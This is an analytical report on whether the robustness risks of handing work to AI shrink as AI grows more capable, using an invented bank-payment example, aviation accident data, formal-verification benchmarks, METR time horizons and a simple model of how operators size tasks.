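# Do the robustness risks of AI automation shrink as AI systems grow more capable?

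## The two arguments and the terms they use

In engineering, robustness is a system's ability to keep working when conditions differ from those its builders planned for. Handing work over to artificial intelligence (AI) can reduce robustness, because the automated system may run well in ordinary conditions but fail badly in unusual ones. People disagree about whether this danger shrinks as AI systems grow more capable. One side attributes it to mediocre engineering, which AI systems that were far better engineers would avoid. The other side expects the danger to remain because people will give more capable AI harder work.

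Suppose a team of people maintains a bank's payment software. The software accepts an instruction to pay someone, checks the balance, screens for fraud, sends a message to a clearing network (the shared system through which banks settle with each other) and updates the accounts. The team is slow and some of the code is very old, but somebody usually knows why an odd-looking rule is there. Later the bank hands the maintenance to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with many steps on their own, such as editing, running and releasing code. The software still does the same job, and for at least a few years the old team could take it back. The agents then extend the software so that it picks a route for each payment among hundreds of networks within milliseconds, rewrites its own fraud rules every hour and moves the bank's cash to match. People could not have built this version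 and cannot follow how it works.

Then a foreign clearing network goes down one morning, comes back, and sends its backlog twice, with the dates in a new format. The human team would probably have noticed the doubled payments and stopped the run by hand. Agents maintaining the old software might have caught them too. In the extended version, the misread dates spread to the fraud rules, the cash positions and the routing before anyone at the bank has started work. Engineers call this tight coupling, a design in which a failure in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in. The bank now needs a fallback, meaning people or simpler systems that can take over when automation fails, but the people who once maintained the old version cannot run the new one.

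The story is invented, but real banks describe the same worry. PNC Financial Services, an American bank, warned in its 2025 annual report that automated systems may have outages, that bad or anomalous data can disrupt them, and that people may sometimes be better at spotting such data. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes the passage. Companies list risks in annual reports partly for legal protection, so the passage doesn't show how often such failures happen.

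### Reliability is not robustness

Capability is how hard a task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate. Task complexity is the number of interacting parts and steps in a task or a system. Counting those is awkward, so researchers often use the time a skilled person would need as a stand-in. Correcting a rounding error in the payment software might take an engineer an hour, while redesigning its routing might take a team years. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

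Reliability is how often a system does its job under the conditions its builders designed and tested it for. Robustness is how well it does that job under other conditions. A car that completes 99.99% of its laps on a warm, dry indoor track may slide off the road in cold rain, where its completion rate could be 10%, or zero. The test correctly measured how the car behaves on a dry track, but nobody can infer its behaviour in rain from that result. Likewise, if the bank's software handles 9,999 of every 10,000 payments correctly on normal days, nobody can use that figure to predict how it will perform on the morning when the date format changes.

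Writers on AI often merge the two ideas. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends, and counts failure on unfamiliar inputs as one of several reliability problems. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks, one of which was "lack of capability or robustness", which adds a third idea, capability. Merging these ideas is harmless for most purposes, but here it hides the disagreement, because a system can become more capable and more reliable on familiar work while behaving as badly as before in unfamiliar conditions.

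*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Stephan Rabanser and colleagues, divides robustness into three parts, according to the kind of disturbance an agent should withstand. Faults are failures in the surrounding infrastructure, such as a clearing network that does not respond in time. Changes of environment alter the form of the data but not its meaning, as the bank's new date format does. Changes of prompt are different wordings of the same request. A customer who writes "end my plan" should get the same result as one who writes "cancel my subscription".

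Once researchers can produce such disturbances on purpose, they can put a number on robustness. *AgentPerturb* (2026), a test of AI agents under controlled disturbances, uses relative degradation:

degradation = 100 × (C − P) / C

where C is the score in clean conditions and P the score with the disturbance. A model that falls from 80 to 60 loses 20 points, or 25% of its clean score. A model that falls from 20 to 10 loses only 10 points, but that is half of what it had. Without the division, weak models would look robust merely because they have little to lose. A limit remains: the score covers the disturbances that the testers thought of, and the bank's bad morning may not be among them.

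The law tends to take a narrower view of robustness. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the European Union's AI Act treats it mainly as resilience to technical faults and points to redundancy and fail-safe mechanisms as the main ways to achieve it. Redundancy would help the bank if a server broke, but it wouldn't fix the date problem, because a second copy of the same software would misread the dates in the same way. This is a correlated failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a cause, such as the same code or the same AI model.

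Fragility is the lack of robustness, a tendency to fail suddenly or badly outside expected conditions. Robustness risk is the expected harm from such failures, or how often they happen multiplied by how much damage each one does. A system can therefore fail less often and still carry more risk if each failure does more damage.

### The objection: better engineers will fix it

The case for expecting robustness risk to shrink has four steps.

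1. Automated systems fail in unusual conditions today because their engineering is mediocre.
2. Future AI systems will be far better engineers than the people and AI systems that write software now.
3. Better engineers build systems that keep working in unusual conditions.
4. So the systems that future AI builds will be robust, and robustness risk will shrink.

A mediocre engineer tests the payment software against the messages that clearing networks sent last year, while a very good one considers what happens if a message arrives twice and makes sure the software pays only once. She leaves a safety margin, which is the gap between the demands on a system and the most it can handle. Where the stakes justify the expense, she may use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification, though someone must first know what to put in the specification. Someone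 who reasons this way would say that the bank's engineers could have foreseen the bad morning and simply failed to.

Much of the worry about automation concerns poor AI. *Slopworld 2035*, a story with analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines hype, overconfidence and greed leading to humanity's ruin by AI systems that are dumber than people. A reader can find that plausible and still think the danger lasts only while AI stays mediocre.

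In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak describes and answers a similar objection about AI safety in general, which includes robust software. The argument is that safety is itself an AI capability, so it should improve with added resources as other capabilities do, and that people will pay for it once AI runs critical applications. Barak thinks this is partly true but doubts that safety will improve quickly enough. Commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but deaths per passenger-kilometre took fifty years to fall roughly a hundredfold, even though everyone involved had strong reasons to want safer flights. He also points to MD5, a method for making digital fingerprints of files. Researchers knew of its weaknesses in 1996 and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems were still using it as late as 2020,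 and engineering skill could not protect organisations that kept delaying the upgrade.

The premise about mediocre engineering is also less secure than it looks. One expert on the panel that Saeri and colleagues convened feared that developers rushing to deploy would choose to ignore rare cases, causing havoc, especially in finance. This is only one expert's opinion, but if it is right, some failures come from haste rather than lack of skill. If the bank's engineers skipped the duplicate-message test to meet a Friday deadline, a more skilled engineer would help only as long as the bank didn't respond by moving the deadline up to Tuesday.

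### The counterargument: better engineers get harder work

Nobody on the other side needs to deny that AI engineers will improve. The counterargument is about what people will do with them.

1. As AI systems grow more capable, people give them more complex work.
2. How often a system fails in unusual conditions depends on its complexity relative to the skill of whoever builds and runs it.
3. If complexity grows about as fast as skill, the relation between them hardly changes.
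4. So fragility persists at every level of capability.

In the bank example, agents that can make the old payment software nearly faultless can also extend it, and the bank has strong commercial reasons to let them. The extended software is then as close to the limit of the new agents' ability as the old software was to the limit of the human team's.

A version of the idea about delegation appears in an online exchange with the AI researcher Andrew Critch. A reader suggested that he was assuming people roll out a technology once its reliability reaches some level X, so work on reliability barely changes how reliable the deployed technology is. Critch said yes. Such work would then mostly bring the rollout forward. The assumption poses a bigger problem for robustness than for reliability, because a bank can measure the share of payments that succeed in testing and go live when it reaches 99.99%,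 but it has no such threshold for conditions it never tested.

Recent experience loosely fits the pattern. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems generally became more reliable in the year after January 2025, that commercial deployment grew greatly as a result, and that systems still commonly made mistakes on more complex tasks. But they also report in the same passage that many kinds of failure became rarer, which an objector can cite. And one year of wider use does not establish that the work became more complex as fast as the systems became more skilled.

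The most important premise is that failure depends on *relative* complexity, meaning the complexity of the task relative to the builder's skill. Both sides can accept that any given AI system fails more often on longer tasks. But the premise also implies that a builder ten times as skilled, working on something ten times as complex, fails just as often. Highly skilled builders may be able to divide large systems into parts that fail separately, in which case added complexity would raise their failure rate less than it would a clumsy builder's. Or the interactions between parts may multiply faster than any builder's understanding, in which case the ratio of complexity to skill understates the risk.

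### Three claims that get run together

The two arguments collide less often than it seems, because people use "AI will become more robust" for three different claims.

**Fixed tasks get safer.** A fixed task is one that stays the same while AI improves, such as running the original payment software. The objection is strongest for these tasks, and the counterargument does not apply to them.

**Frontier tasks get safer.** A frontier task is one near the limit of what the best current AI can do. As AI improves, different tasks become frontier tasks. For the bank, the frontier task is first maintaining the old software and later running the extended version. The counterargument denies that frontier tasks get safer.

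**Society's total risk falls.** The total depends on how often systems fail across all the tasks people have handed over to them, old and new, and on how much damage those failures cause.

Some invented figures for the bank show how the risk on a fixed task can fall while the total risk rises. Suppose the old software, under the first AI agents, fails badly once in ten years at a cost of $1 million, an expected loss of $100,000 a year. Better agents cut that to once in a hundred years, or $10,000 a year, so the fixed task becomes ten times safer. Meanwhile the bank has started using the extended software for its other business. That software also fails once in ten years, but it affects everything the bank does, and each failure costs $50 million. The bank's total expected loss is now $5.01 million a year, about fifty times the original $100,000.

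If frontier tasks do get safer, and the extended software fails only once in fifty years, the expected loss is still $1.01 million a year, ten times the starting figure. The total can also fall without frontier tasks getting safer. If the extended software fails once in ten years but a good fallback limits the damage to $500,000, the bank expects to lose $60,000 a year, less than it did at the start. So we can conclude very little about the total from evidence that AI has become safer at last year's tasks, or that it still makes mistakes on the hardest new ones.

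For forecasters, the difference decides whether fragile automation is a temporary or a lasting problem. If it is temporary, a bank can accept some failures for a few years, or wait for better agents, and expect the problem to fade. If it is lasting, the bank must pay for fallbacks, margins and trained staff in every generation of the software, and how fast it can safely adopt new AI depends on how fast it can rebuild them. Existing expert estimates do not distinguish between these two possibilities. The panel that Saeri and colleagues convened in late 2025 gave each of the 24 risks, including lack of capability or robustness, at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 (for instance, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses), even if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. Specialists in a risk tend to give higher estimates than experienced forecasters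 do. A five-year horizon is also too short to tell whether the risk would fade with AI systems much more capable than those of 2030.

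## The case that better engineers build more robust systems

The objection assumes that better engineers build systems that keep working in unusual conditions. AI engineers could plausibly outdo people at avoiding defects, testing widely, monitoring constantly, sharing lessons and using mathematical proof, each of which would make failures rarer. The objection doesn't require them to make no mistakes at all, as some people expect of a sufficiently intelligent engineer.

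### How AI engineers could prevent failures

Suppose the bank's engineers change the payment software 1,000 times a year, and one change in 100 introduces a serious defect. The bank then gets ten serious defects a year. If agents made the same number of changes with an error rate of one in 10,000, it would get one every ten years. Part of this gain can come from tools. *It's time to be right*, an April 2026 essay by an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends programming languages that rule out whole classes of error. But if the bank responds to the lower error rate by making 100,000 changes a year, it will again have ten serious defects a year.

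People usually test software on examples they happen to think of. In property-based testing, an engineer instead writes a rule that should always hold, such as "the bank never carries out the same instruction twice", and a program generates thousands of inputs to look for one that breaks it. An AI agent could do this for every rule in the payment software. It could also try combinations that no human tester has time for, such as a late message, a duplicate and a server restart in the same second. It still couldn't test everything, because a single 64-bit number in a payment message has about 18 billion billion possible values, and trying a billion of them every second would take almost 600 years.

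Agents could also monitor the software without getting tired. In *Safety-III*, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), writes that the purpose of such monitoring is to check that the designers' assumptions still hold in operation. An agent that compared the date in every incoming message with the calendar could have stopped the bank's errors at the first misread payment.

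Lessons from failure can also spread more widely among AI systems than among human engineers. When engineers at one bank discover that a clearing network may send its backlog twice, engineers at other banks may never hear about it. If an AI model has the same blind spot, its developer can correct it in every copy. However, every copy also shares the blind spots that nobody has found yet, which can lead to correlated failures.

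Companies have a commercial reason to want all this. The AWS essay argues that defects, more than lack of capability, will limit how widely people use AI agents. People put up with frequent mistakes when the stakes are low. When mistakes are rare but serious, as with the bank's payment software, only experts can safely use the agent. Someone has to review and debug its work, and debugging often takes more understanding than building did.

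### The airline record

Commercial aviation gives the best historical support for the objection, because aircraft became more automated and more complex over six decades while accidents became rarer. Commercial jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than five ten years later, according to Boeing data quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) shows that the rate fell a further 60% between the last two decades. The number of fatal accidents fell by about half, even though departures rose by 22%.

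Airbus sorts jets into four generations by technology in *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958–2025* (2026). Each rate in the table is an average over the ten years up to the date in brackets.

| Generation | In service from | What was new | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and gauges, early autopilots | 2.45 (about 1981) |
| 2 | 1964 | More elaborate autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 (about 2008) |
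| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, flight computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 (2025) |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire with flight envelope protection | 0.04 (2025) |

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. Flight envelope protection blocks commands that would take the aircraft outside the speeds and angles at which it can fly safely. Airbus' *Accident Rates* reports that fatal accidents from loss of control were 91% rarer in generation 4 aircraft, which have this protection, than in generation 3, and that generation 4 had none in the last decade. Fatal crashes in which a working aircraft hits the ground under the crew's control fell by 87% from generation 2 to generation 3, which introduced navigation displays and terrain warnings. These accidents tend to happen in unusual conditions, such as when a crew loses track of a mountain in cloud, so automation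 here seems to have improved robustness itself.

The comparison between generations overstates the effect of design. The generation 1 figure is for flights around 1981, when airports, training and air traffic control were all worse than they are now. Comparing generations 3 and 4 in 2025 is fairer, and the newer aircraft had between a quarter and a third of the older ones' accident rate. But those aircraft also differ in age. All three fatal accidents that Boeing counted in 2025 involved generation 3 aircraft. Two were cargo planes more than 30 years old, and the third aircraft collided with an army helicopter, which a newer cockpit might not have prevented. Both manufacturers also leave out the June 2025 crash of an Air India Boeing 787, a generation 4 aircraft, which killed 260 people on board and on the ground, because investigators had not established its cause when the summaries appeared.

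Aviation's engineers also worked under institutions that made them careful. Leveson argues that many of the most effective improvements came in the social and organisational parts of air transport. Regulators generally must approve a new system before anyone uses it, and then check how airlines operate it. Investigators study each accident to find out why the existing safeguards failed. Airbus itself credits regulation, training and safety culture. It says the industry took up human factors in the 1970s, made crew teamwork training standard in the 1980s and turned to how organisations manage safety in the 1990s.

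Differences in accident rates between airlines also support this case. According to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, its members had 0.80 accidents per million flights in 2021–2025, against 1.27 for all airlines. Airlines buy from the same few manufacturers, so the way they operate and maintain aircraft probably explains part of the gap, although routes, airports and the age of fleets differ too. IATA, which counts turboprops as well as jets, reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, a higher rate than the one in 16 million that Barak gives.

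Aircraft also changed slowly. Generation 4 aircraft entered service in 1988 and still made 59% of flights in 2025. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* credits "continuous incremental enhancements" alongside the new generations. Engineers had decades to find the flaws in each design, whereas the bank's agents rewrite the fraud rules every hour.

Leveson also describes how the priorities of aircraft designers affect robustness. Military designers build unstable aircraft because they manoeuvre better, even though only a computer can adjust the controls fast enough to fly them. Airliner designers have been slow to do the same because they do not trust automation alone to keep an aircraft safe. Drones have a surprisingly poor safety record, but armed forces use them anyway because they weigh the trade-offs differently. So skilled engineers can build robust systems, but someone still has to choose robustness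 over agility or price.

Nobody can divide the credit exactly, since designs, training and rules all changed in the same decades. But particular kinds of accident became less common after particular inventions, which is good evidence that engineering mattered a great deal. However, an airliner's job has changed little since the 1960s. It still carries people between airports at roughly the same speed, so the industry could use its growing skill to do a nearly fixed task more safely. When the bank extends its payment software, it applies its skill to a harder task. The airline record therefore supports the objection strongly for fixed tasks under strict regulation, and much less for frontier tasks.

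### Proving that software works

Testing covers only the inputs that someone tries, but formal verification can cover every input at once. For example, it can prove that a function returns the largest number in any non-empty list.

1. An engineer writes the function. It holds on to the first number, reads the others in turn, and switches to any number larger than the one it holds.
2. She writes the specification. The result must be in the list, and nothing in the list may be larger. She also records an assumption, that the list contains at least one number.
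3. She looks for a statement that stays true while the function runs, which programmers call a loop invariant. Here it is: after reading *k* numbers, the function holds the largest of those *k*.
4. She proves the invariant. It is true for *k* = 1, because a single number is the largest of itself. If it is true for *k*, it is also true for *k* + 1, because the function keeps whichever is larger, the number it holds or the new one.
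5. After the function has read all *n* numbers, it holds the largest of the whole list, as the specification requires.
6. A program called a verifier checks every step.

The proof covers lists of any length, including lists that no tester would think to try. The specification needs both halves. If the engineer required only that nothing in the list be larger than the result, a function that returned 100 for the list 5, 3, 7 would pass.

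Writing such proofs takes combined expertise in programming, specification and logic, but checking them is easy. This suits AI well, because an agent can produce many wrong proofs before finding a right one, and the verifier will reject every wrong one.

AI systems have become much better at this work. DafnyBench tests models on 782 programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The model receives the code and the specification without the invariants and other hints that the verifier needs, and must put them back. The best model solved 68% of the programs when the test appeared, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reported a rise to 96% within a year. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that 96% is the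 share of programs that at least one model solved, and that the best single model reached about 89%.

Bursuc and colleagues also built a harder test with 12,504 formal specifications, where a model must write both the code and the proof for each one. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for programs in the language Rust) and 27% in Lean, a language that mathematicians also use.

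Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*. In their system, agents split a proof into parts and work on them in parallel, and the hardest proofs took more than 300 agents. The system used one of Anthropic's standard models with no extra training. It proved or disproved the statements in all 189 tasks of an established test called VERINA and in 597 of the 600 tasks of another, NTP4VC.

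Because those tests had become too easy, Ganguly and colleagues made a harder one. They had an agent solve programming puzzles in Rust, translated 2,045 of the programs into Lean and generated statements about how they behave. Proofs about these programs must deal with details that textbook versions ignore, such as numbers that grow too large for the computer to store in the space provided. The system proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 statements, with a limit of 30 minutes for each. The other 47.3% may not all be failures, because some of the generated statements were meant to be false, and false statements can't be proved.

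This evidence makes the premise that proofs take little effort to produce much stronger than it was two years ago, at least for small programs. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) points out that some earlier Dafny tests used textbook tasks averaging 19 lines of code. Ganguly and colleagues included only programs that compute an answer from their inputs, and excluded those that keep a changing record of past events. Payment software consists largely of such records, including balances, queues and lists of messages it has already handled.

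### A correct proof of the wrong thing

A proof shows that code meets its specification, but not that the specification describes what the code should do. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the same task of finding the largest number. The program always returns 0, even when given 5, 3 and 7, and the verifier accepts it because the specification requires only that the result not be negative.

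They then measured the gap between what a verifier checks and what the user wanted. Using Claude Opus 4.7, they ran an existing method in which a model writes Dafny code and a tool translates it into Python. On a set of simple programming problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of 1,640 attempts. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% stated no guarantee about their results, and only 1.9% had a guarantee that referred to a separately defined specification. For most programs, then, the verifier had confirmed only lesser properties, such as that the program eventually stops. This makes the 99.1% acceptance rate a poor measure of correctness, though many of the programs may still have been correct, and the method's instructions never asked for a general guarantee.

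Vempaty and colleagues' other result is a bigger problem for the objection. They built their own system, which rejects any program whose guarantee does not refer to a specification. Even so, 11.5% of the verified programs on one set of Rust problems, and 14.8% on another, failed tests that the system had no access to. Specifications that missed part of the requirement probably caused many of these failures, though faulty tests or tools could account for some.

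The bank's specification might assume that dates arrive as day, month and year. Even software with a flawless proof could then fail when the format changes, because the proof holds only while the assumption does. An objector can answer that writing down the assumption solves half the problem, because a monitor can then check every message against it and halt payments when one doesn't fit. AI can also help test specifications by checking whether they reject answers known to be wrong. Vempaty and colleagues recommend a check of this kind, and it would expose the weak specification above, provided someone knows that 0 is the wrong answer.

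### Work that nobody can specify

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, worked as a physicist from 2015 to 2021 at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor package that had to work inside the Sun's corona. He says they could do this because they knew exactly what each part had to do in every situation they cared about. A sensor, for example, had to report a certain quantity every so many milliseconds, within stated limits of noise and drift, over a stated range of conditions. He argues that nobody has that knowledge for the most valuable work.

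When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have written a specification for running a modern cloud-computing business, because no such business existed. An AI system that could found, staff and run a company as innovative as Amazon for years without human help would be valuable precisely because it did things that nobody knew how to specify. Byrnes concludes that there is an enormous economic incentive to build AI for work that high-reliability engineering, as we know it, cannot cover.

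If he is right, the problem extends beyond proofs. Testing requires knowing which results are wrong, and monitoring requires knowing what normal operation looks like. Both are harder to define for a company in a new kind of business. The argument therefore supports the other side of the debate, because it implies that the best tools of better engineering work on settled tasks and become less effective as people hand over more open-ended ones.

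One answer is to specify what the AI must *not* do. Leveson describes how safety engineers work from hazards, meaning states of a system that can lead to losses, and prefer designs that make those states impossible. Hospitals, for example, can use oxygen and feeding tubes with incompatible connectors. The AWS essay favours strict rules on what an agent may do with its tools. Similarly, the bank could let an AI system devise any business strategy, while a small verified program stops it from moving more than $10 million in an hour. Byrnes replies that nobody knows how to apply such engineering methods to a rule such as "don't break the law". That objection holds for a ban on misleading customers, which is hard to check, but a limit on transfers is easy to check, so prohibitions protect well against some kinds of damage and hardly at all against others.

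Another answer is to use trial and error, starting small and fixing what goes wrong. Byrnes thinks this fails when people use an AI system in conditions too different from those in which they could safely test it. His main concern is AI that could take power from people, where a single failure might be final. Most failures of automated businesses would not be final, so trial and error deserves more credit there than in the case that concerns him. People have always run companies without a specification, and society copes with the many that fail because they mostly fail separately. That protection would weaken if thousands of companies ran on copies of one model.

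Byrnes suspects that a workable specification would describe an AI system's motives or dispositions rather than its particular actions. He says he doesn't know how to write one, but he does not claim that the problem is insoluble.

### Mediocre AI, and checks built for people

*Slopworld 2035*, by a writer who uses the name titotal, attributes the danger to AI that isn't capable enough for the work people give it. In the story, an architecture firm replaces 99% of its architects with a chatbot that produces beautiful pictures of buildings. One apartment block has no boiler room, a basement that doesn't line up with the local pipes, and permanent mould. The method spreads anyway because it is so cheap, and other industries dismiss their experts too. Officials later connect an AI early-warning system to the nuclear arsenal after it performs well in more than a million hours of simulation. The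 system mistakes a cluster of balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war. In this report's terms, it was reliable in simulation but not robust outside it.

The author, titotal, calls the story improbable and says it is not a forecast. It would require somewhat better AI than today's and a public much more willing to accept AI. Many people already dislike AI, so titotal expects a backlash and new regulation long before things got that bad, unless a small group had gained enough power to ignore voters. But titotal considers the story more likely than the usual scenarios of superhuman AI taking over, because it requires much less capable AI and could happen even if that AI had only good intentions.

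Better AI would have prevented the deaths in the story, but titotal also argues that many of the same problems could remain even if AI improved greatly, as long as hype grows faster than capability. On that view, the danger depends on how far people's trust in AI exceeds what it can do, so better engineering reduces the danger only if that trust doesn't grow just as fast.

Even AI that outperforms the people it replaces can make an organisation more fragile. In *Why You Can't Just Swap Humans for AI*, Woods (2026) reports the argument of MIT computer scientist Armando Solar-Lezama that peer review, layers of management and compliance procedures developed to catch human faults such as forgetfulness, fatigue and inconsistency. A company that replaces people with AI one for one, he argues, keeps those checks but gets different faults, which the checks may never have had to catch.

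Suppose a bank requires two employees to approve every large payment. Each overlooks one bad payment in 100, and they make their mistakes independently, so only one bad payment in 10,000 gets past both. The bank then replaces them with two copies of an AI model that overlooks only one bad payment in 1,000. If both copies always overlook the same payments, one bad payment in 1,000 now gets through. That is ten times as many as before, even though each copy overlooks a tenth as many as an employee did.

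A good engineer could repair this, perhaps by pairing the model with a differently built one or with a person who looks only at unfamiliar kinds of payment. Solar-Lezama recommends reorganising the work and does not oppose automation. He expects AI to take over tasks whose results are easy to check, but thinks most tasks are not like that. One of his examples is the design of large software, where a team may not find out that it chose the wrong structure until a year later, when a feature that should have been simple requires a complete rewrite. He also worries that companies will believe the claims made for AI coding tools and dismiss their programmers before the tools can replace them.

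## A model of capability, task size and failure

According to the counterargument, failure depends on how complex a task is relative to the skill of whoever does it. A small mathematical model can show what follows as skill grows. It needs a measure of skill, a rule for how success falls as tasks get larger, and an assumption about which tasks people hand over to AI. The measure comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, and the rule comes from Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford.

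### Measuring capability in hours of human work

METR gives AI agents tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score automatically. It also times skilled people on the same tasks and uses an average of their successful times as the task's length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. Each agent attempts each task several times. METR then fits a curve in which the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, it estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, at 5 hours 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from under three hours to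 just over twelve.

This doesn't mean that the model can work alone for five hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A long task must also be hard to divide into smaller ones. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. At the bank, correcting a thousand unrelated rounding errors would be many short tasks, while redesigning the payment routing, where each fix exposes a new problem, would be one long task.

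### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation of METR's curves. An agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, counted in human time, however far it has already got. Radioactive atoms decay in this way, so the 50% horizon works like a half-life. If *t* is the length of the task and *T* is the agent's 50% horizon, the success rate *S* is:

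S = 2^(−t/T)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. In Ord's example, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The formula would hold if a task consisted of many steps in a row, each with its own small chance of going wrong, and the agent could not recover from a mistake.

On a task that takes a person one hour, an agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds 50% of the time. An agent with a four-hour horizon succeeds at the same task 84% of the time, and one with a sixteen-hour horizon succeeds 96% of the time. Failures fall from one attempt in two to about one in 24.

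Now suppose people always give the agent tasks a tenth as long as its horizon. An agent with a one-hour horizon gets six-minute tasks, and an agent with a sixteen-hour horizon gets 96-minute tasks. Both succeed 93% of the time, so the failure rate stays at 7% even though capability has grown sixteenfold.

The first result is the objection and the second is the counterargument, and both follow from the same formula.

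The ratio of *T* to *t* also works as a safety margin. Suppose the bank's new date format makes the payment system harder to handle and cuts the agents' horizon to a fifth of its usual length. On tasks a tenth as long as the usual horizon, the failure rate rises from 7% to 29%. If the bank had kept an agent with a sixteen-hour horizon on one-hour tasks, the rate would rise less, from 4% to 19%. METR's tests don't measure how large such a cut would be, or whether it would be smaller for better agents.

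### How large a task would an operator choose?

The counterargument relies on the assumption that task size grows with capability, but an operator who weighs gains against losses might not assign larger tasks to more capable systems. The model below is this report's own illustration and uses invented numbers.

An operator, such as the bank, picks the length of the tasks it gives to an agent. A successful task earns *t*, the hours of human work it replaces. A failed task costs *c·t^β*, where *c* is the cost of failing at a one-hour task, and *β* (beta) sets how quickly the cost grows as tasks get larger. The expected gain from one task is:

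V = t·S − c·t^β·(1 − S)

Take *β* = 1 first, so that a task twice as large costs twice as much when it fails, and let *c* be 9. The operator then breaks even at a success rate of 90%. Writing *x* for *t/T*, the gain becomes:

V = T·x·(10·2^(−x) − 9)

*T* only multiplies the whole expression, so the best *x* is about 0.075 for every agent. For an agent with a ten-hour horizon, that means 45-minute tasks with an expected gain of 22 minutes each, compared with about 20 minutes for tasks of 30 or 60 minutes. At the best size, the agent fails 5% of the time whether *T* is one hour or a thousand, but the damage from each failure grows in proportion to *T*. The counterargument had to assume that task size grows in proportion to skill, but in this model operators choose larger tasks for more capable agents because that maximizes their expected gain.

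As long as failures are rare, the failure rate falls as capability grows if *β* is above 1, and rises if *β* is below 1. Rare failures occur at a rate of roughly 0.69·*t/T*. Putting this rate into the formula and solving for the best *t* shows that the chosen task size grows as *T^(1/β)*, so the failure rate changes as *T^(1/β − 1)*. The table gives exact solutions for *c* = 9, with costs in hours or minutes of human work.

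| β | Horizon | Chosen task | Failure rate | Cost of one failure | Expected loss per hour of work attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 hour | 40 seconds | 0.8% | 57 minutes | 39 minutes |
| 0.5 | 10 hours | 58 minutes | 6.5% | 8.9 hours | 36 minutes |
| 1 | 1 hour | 4.5 minutes | 5% | 40 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 1 | 10 hours | 45 minutes | 5% | 6.7 hours | 27 minutes |
| 2 | 1 hour | 13 minutes | 13% | 23 minutes | 15 minutes |
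| 2 | 10 hours | 42 minutes | 5% | 4.5 hours | 18 minutes |

With *β* = 2, damage grows faster than task size, as it might when a larger change to the payment software affects more of its other parts. Large failures do so much damage that the operator uses much of the agent's new skill to fail less often, and the failure rate drops from about 13% to about 5%. With *β* = 0.5, most of the damage is something like a fixed call-out fee for an engineer. An operator with a weak agent avoids this fee by handing over only tiny tasks, and accepts a higher risk of failure as the agent improves.

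The last column gives the objection less support. The expected loss per hour of work hardly changes with capability in any of the three cases, and with *β* = 2 it rises slightly even as the failure rate falls. The operator keeps enlarging the tasks until the next minute of work would add as much expected loss as gain, so a better agent mostly does more work at about the same loss per hour.

All this assumes that the operator bears the full cost of its failures, but a failed payment run may mostly harm other banks and their customers. Suppose the operator bears only a third of the cost, so that with *β* = 1 it acts as if *c* were 3. It then chooses tasks at a fifth of the horizon and accepts a failure rate of about 13% instead of 5%. The operator still makes a profit, but once everyone else's losses are included, each hour of work attempted destroys about 18 minutes' worth of value. A more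 capable agent makes the tasks larger but doesn't change those proportions.

The model leaves out a lot. A real bank may not know its agents' horizon, may run out of larger tasks to assign them, and should give bankruptcy more weight than it gets in an average of gains and losses. That extra weight acts like a high *β*, because it makes the largest failures count for more.

### From one task to total risk

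Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, split the expected loss from one automated decision into three factors:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure) × average damage when harm occurs

The first factor depends on the system's quality, the second on whether anyone can stop a bad output before it takes effect, and the third on the stakes. Multiplying by the number of tasks gives the total.

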